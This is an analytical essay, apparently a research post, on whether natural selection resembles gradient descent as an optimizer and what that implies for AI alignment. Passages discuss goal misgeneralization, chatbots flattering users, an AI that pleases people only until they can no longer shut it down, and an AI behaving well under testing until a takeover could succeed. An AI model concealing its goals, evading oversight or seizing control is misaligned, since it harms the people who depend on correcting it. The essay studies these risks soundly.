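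Adam, a widely used training method, doesn't match natural selection as it stands. It keeps a running average of past gradients and continues in that direction even when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population without selection can move only by chance. Grimmer therefore replaces the momentum with extra variance along the direction of past progress. This strengthens selection when the current gradient points the same way and has no effect when the two are at right angles. Adam also uses the current gradient to set its step sizes, so Grimmer changes it to use only earlier gradients. The altered version still climbed a narrow, curving ridge that plain noisy gradient ascent failed to climb.

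The derivation depends on asexual reproduction, in which offspring inherit a parent's whole genome, apart from new mutations. A researcher can therefore divide the population into lineages in any way, follow each one separately and add them back together, weighted by their reproductive success. The method would not work with sexual reproduction, which mixes lineages, or with frequency-dependent selection, in which lineages affect one another's fitness. The proof therefore suits a culture of dividing bacteria much better than moths or lizards.

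This freedom to divide the population also limits what the proof can show. If a researcher follows only one organism in each generation, the cloud has no variance, so the learning rate is zero. The lineage then wanders at random, and selection appears only in how many descendants each lineage leaves. Grimmer regards this description as completely faithful too. The learning rate therefore depends partly on how the researcher groups the organisms, and the same evolution can look like gradient ascent or a random walk.

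### Where the fitness function comes from

These results show that a process can follow a gradient, on average, without anything in it representing the gradient. So steady progress up a slope is not evidence that something inside the process measures the slope.

The proofs don't show that natural selection has an objective to follow. Sourbut assumes f at the start. Grimmer calls his fitness function "user-defined" and contrasts it with the implicit fitness of programs in Tierra and Avida. To apply either proof to moths in a wood, a biologist would have to work out a function from the bark, the birds and the frost. The proof would then show that the moths evolve roughly as if something were scoring them by that function, but only the biologist's notes would represent it.

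Even a perfect match between the updates would not make the 2019 definition apply to both processes, as the two imaginary machines show. It would only mean that whether the definition applies matters less for questions we can answer from the updates alone, such as where a process is heading.

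## What is left of evolution as a base optimizer

People who call evolution a base optimizer usually do so to draw a conclusion about AI. Some of these conclusions require only that selection has a criterion. Others require that the criterion is definite, or that someone chose it. Explicit representation matters less here than the 2019 definition implies. Where it does matter, the relevant representation is mostly inside the trained system, not the training process.

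### Selection can produce systems with other goals

The most modest claim is that choosing systems by a criterion can produce a system that pursues something other than that criterion. Hubinger and colleagues meant this when they called evolution an existence proof of sorts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the same point with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could also hide nuts as part of a plan, and it might do so better than real squirrels, which left more than 70 per cent of their nuts unrecovered in the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares found. But such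 a plan requires a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had such a brain.

This story does not depend on whether anything represents fitness. The two imaginary machines train identical language models, so if the first machine's network pursues something other than the stored objective, the second's does too.

AI researchers no longer need evolution to establish this claim, because they have seen it happen in training. *IABIED Book Review* (January 2026) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun, which resembles the maze Hubinger had imagined. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

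Even hostile critics accept that a selection process *can* produce goals that don't match its criterion. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, posted on LessWrong on 6 January 2026, the user peralice has no objection to this claim but thinks that evolution supports little beyond it. One reader replied that the real argument never mentions evolution. According to this reader, training a large network until its loss is low doesn't reveal how it does so, and therefore nobody can safely infer what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for the argument, perhaps the central one.

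Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more than that. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, paraphrases them as holding that knowing how a mind was selected or trained lets you predict little about what it will want outside those conditions. A single case of mismatch can't show that mismatches are usual or large. Their book's pessimism also depends on other premises, for instance that the goals people could live with are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and that developers will not find and fix the worst mismatches in time.

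### Whether people are misaligned with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two aliens predicting what evolved humans will want. One expects people to care only about inclusive genetic fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other expects a mixture of drives that used to go along with fitness. *IABIED Book Review* explains that the second alien was right, because people use contraception and eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. The review concludes that humans are misaligned with the objective of natural selection.

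That is a stronger claim, because a target must exist before anything can miss it. According to LessWrong's index page, evolution has a single clear criterion, relative reproductive fitness. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write of the "single, unified objective" that our ancestors were "trained" for, though they concede in a footnote on the same page that natural selection is "not a particularly simple or unified process".

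Whether humans count as aligned with evolution depends on what evolution is taken to optimize. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, takes the objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, and by that measure humans are an enormous success. peralice thinks it matters what "gene" means. If selection favoured copies of the DNA molecule, animals could easily keep several spare genomes in every cell, but they don't, and human red blood cells discard theirs. What spreads is an inherited trait, whatever encodes it, and since most people want a future full of people much like themselves, peralice considers humans somewhat aligned. A commenter pointed out that people have babies at a rate far above chance and far below the maximum, and thought that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" was a matter of interpretation.

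This disagreement is partly about outcomes and partly about motives. Cannell counts gene copies, whereas the two aliens predict what people will *want*. A system can score very well on the base objective while pursuing a different one, so even if gene copies are the right thing to count, a large human population doesn't show that human goals match evolution's objective.

Sotala, who described the moth breeder, compares human motives with the traits that selection favoured. People want to have sex, have children and look after the children they have, and he sees no sign that any of these desires is new or has gone away. He considers contraception a poor example of a break with the past, because people limited their families long before it existed. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to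 camp, so they tend to want fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Modern families may therefore be small because people are weighing the same desires in new circumstances.

He draws an inference about AI from this that contradicts the usual one. Someone who trains a network to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout, whereas natural selection favoured light moths, then dark ones, then light ones again. Training an AI to care about human values therefore seems to him more like selecting people to care about their children than like optimizing them for fitness. People kept caring about their children as they became vastly more capable, which he considers weak evidence that an AI's goals would also last as its abilities grew. The AI's goals might last even better, because it would have been trained for one thing, while people were selected for many competing desires.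 He is wary of relying on any analogy with evolution, including his own.

A commenter agreed that the old drives persist but thought that this was the danger. An AI might always have wanted something strange, and have pleased people because they would otherwise switch it off. Once they could no longer do so, the same desire would lead to very different behaviour. Sotala accepted this, but replied that he was disputing the stronger claim that an AI's behaviour will by default depart unrecognizably from its training. He thought many readers took that claim from the comparison.

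I would put the main weakness of Sotala's inference elsewhere.

He says that selection favoured caring about children and that people still care about children, but he chose that description of what selection favoured partly by looking at what people care about. One could equally say that training favoured running to the end of the level in CoinRun, and that the program still does so. Nobody accepts that description, because the written reward was for the coin. Human evolution has no written reward, and a description based on the finished product will always make the product look well aligned, much as the made-up objective gives a rock a perfect score.

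People can be called misaligned with evolution only if its objective is fixed independently of how people turned out. It would help if something represented that objective, but this isn't strictly necessary. Expected fitness does not depend on what anybody wants, and a biologist could in principle ask whether people with a stronger desire for children would have left more descendants. peralice doubts that the answer is obvious, since such people might have spent less time on the other activities that keep children alive. There may also be no single answer if a trait's fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

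### An inner problem without an outer one

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an outer and an inner alignment problem, and only the inner one has a counterpart in evolution. Nobody intended anything by natural selection, so its criterion cannot fall short of what anyone intended. *IABIED Book Review* defines the outer objective as one that programmers specify, but its example is inclusive genetic fitness, which no one specified.

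This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case less than it might seem to, since, according to the same review, their main worry is the inner problem. They think that developers could not reliably aim a superintelligence at any goal, however well chosen. But people who reason from evolution can easily mistake an outer failure for an inner one. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare chatbots that flatter their users to squirrels that hoard nuts, but they also say that training often rewarded the chatbots for flattery. If it did, a model that flatters is doing what the base objective favoured, and the fault is at least partly in the objective. The squirrel comparison can't illustrate this kind of fault, because evolution has no designer whose wishes the objective "leave more descendants" could fail to express.

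The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. A developer who finds that the reward favours flattery can change the reward. If the reward was right and the model learned to flatter anyway, changing the reward may not help, and the developer may need more varied training situations, in which flattering the user and helping them require different responses.

### Whether gradient descent has goals

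peralice's most obvious objection to the comparison is that evolution is not a person and has no goals. A commenter replied that gradient descent has none either and "merely performs the optimization". The people who start a training run have goals, but the commenter compared them to a hypothetical alien who seeded the earth with its first replicator four billion years ago, and considered the alien irrelevant.

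The reply is right about gradient descent. Calculating a slope and taking a step do not involve wanting anything, and a loss function written in code is not a desire. The dispute is therefore about agency, though it appears to be about representation, and natural selection and gradient descent do not differ in agency. In any case, peralice thinks people can get around the objection by imagining a goal for evolution and restating the argument in terms of that goal.

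The alien is more relevant than the commenter thought, however. If it had wanted the earth to produce good musicians, for example, one could ask whether selecting for descendants was a sensible way to get them. That would be an outer alignment problem, which arises only when someone intends the process to produce something, as someone always does in a real training run.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that these people are still not in the position of engineers. They say the human role in developing AI is "that of natural selection", because developers reward behaviour without knowing what structures inside the network produce it. A MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, made a similar point in an online discussion of the book. He said that programmers never write code that means "give honest answers". They only have tests that approximate honesty, and they keep the systems that do better on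 them.

A training program explicitly represents a loss function or a reward, but usually not what its developers hope to get. Its code may contain no representation of honesty, just as nothing in a tree represents fitness. In this respect, training is closer to natural selection in a wood. But the developers have an idea of honesty and can notice when a system that passed the tests lies, while no one in the wood can notice a similar failure.

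### How finely each process can aim

Another group of objections starts from the fact that gradient descent adjusts the network itself, while natural selection adjusts only a genome, which influences how a brain grows and learns. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a generation of animals that together perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, all of which is lost when they die. Differential reproduction slightly alters the mix of traits only after that.

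peralice concludes that the human case is very weak evidence about training. No genome could guarantee an adult who wants something as abstract as the spread of its genes, whatever its upbringing, so it means little that evolution failed to produce one. The equivalent in AI would be to choose a network's architecture and a few settings such as the learning rate, and hope that the right goals followed. Nobody proposes to do that. Several critics prefer to compare training with what happens inside one human life, where built-in rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness shape what a person comes to value.

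Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, finished in August 2025, they describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Unlike the 2019 definition, this description doesn't mention representing an objective. They then explain how much less natural selection can store. The human genome has about three billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up roughly a thousand times as much space, and gradient descent calculates a slope for each one at every step.

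They see this as a reason for more pessimism. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly. Because a genome has so little room, the simplest way to make someone seem friendly was often to make them a real friend. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that acts like a friend in every situation the system has encountered without being a friend.

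A LessWrong essay responding to the book draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. As Yudkowsky himself had pointed out, genomes contain no concept of fitness, and people took thousands of years to form one. Selection could hardly make our ancestors want something they couldn't think about. But a large language model can define inclusive genetic fitness and describe what its developers are trying to achieve. Training might therefore connect the right concept to the model's motives, which selection could not do for animals that lacked the concept. The essay grants that a model can understand a goal without adopting it.

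Representation does matter here, but in the trained system. A squirrel with a concept of fitness might have come to want it, even though nothing in the wood represented fitness. A network without a concept of honesty could not come to value honesty as such, even if its loss function somehow defined honesty exactly. The 2019 definition, applied to the base optimizer, instead requires the objective to be represented in the base optimizer itself.

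Davis (2024) presents the dispute over whether these differences matter as a dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*. The pessimist, Doomimir, says that he keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent do not bear on the lessons he draws. This is reasonable if the lesson is that such a process can go wrong, but harder to defend if the lesson is about how likely that is, because the likelihood may depend on the details he sets aside.

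### Breeding as the better comparison

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely do both across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme at every stage, he thinks it might not break down until the humans being bred were far more capable than people are now.

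The LessWrong essay develops this with the example of dogs. Over thousands of years, people chose which dogs to keep and controlled their living conditions, much as developers choose both the rewards and the training data. Dogs now respond to human faces with a rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and most breeds seldom attack people without provocation. Nobody bred dogs to maximize their fitness, so it would be odd to complain that they don't. The essay is more tentative about a superintelligent dog, which might decide to replace its owners with kinder ones.

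Methodical breeding meets the 2019 definition because the breeder has the objective in mind, but this representation does not by itself explain the good results. If someone wrote down a breeding rule, handed it to a machine and never looked at the animals again, the objective would still be explicit, but nobody would notice if the puppies started biting. Christiano's optimism depends on breeders who keep watching and change the criterion when something goes wrong. Explicit representation helps with this only because a written rule is easier to change than a natural environment such as a wood.

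The choice of criterion also affects what sort of character to expect. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, considers whether any product of natural selection may share some human vices, since selection is ruthlessly competitive and altruism evolves only under specific conditions. The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, wrote that developers can train *against* a desire for power, which evolution could not do and instead rewarded intensely. He also noted that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in new environments, while developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to reveal misbehavior.

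Breeding did not reassure the MIRI staff member. He gave the example of tigers, which look bright orange to humans. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Developers likewise select only on what they test, and a system may be very strange in ways that no test detects. Dog breeders have the advantage of starting with an animal whose nature they largely know, but even they could not produce pugs and bulldogs without giving them trouble breathing.

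A critic replied that this makes the outcome of training sound more arbitrary than it is. Many different networks would pass the same tests, but gradient descent seems to favour those that compute simple functions, so some are far more likely than others. Developers can also supply billions of examples of what they want, whereas no one could breed a dog to speak English. The staff member accepted that the preference for simple functions was real, but not that it was strong enough to rely on. Settling this would require finding out which functions training favours and whether the simplest ones that fit the data are safe, which the examples of dogs and tigers cannot show.

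Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, raised a difficulty that would remain even with an attentive breeder. He imagined a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. However gradually the army grows, testing the general while a coup would fail reveals little about what he will do once it could succeed. Breeders have never faced this problem because dogs have never been able to take control from their owners. Even if developers wrote out their objective in full and checked every behaviour they could observe, they would still be testing the system while it had reason to behave well.
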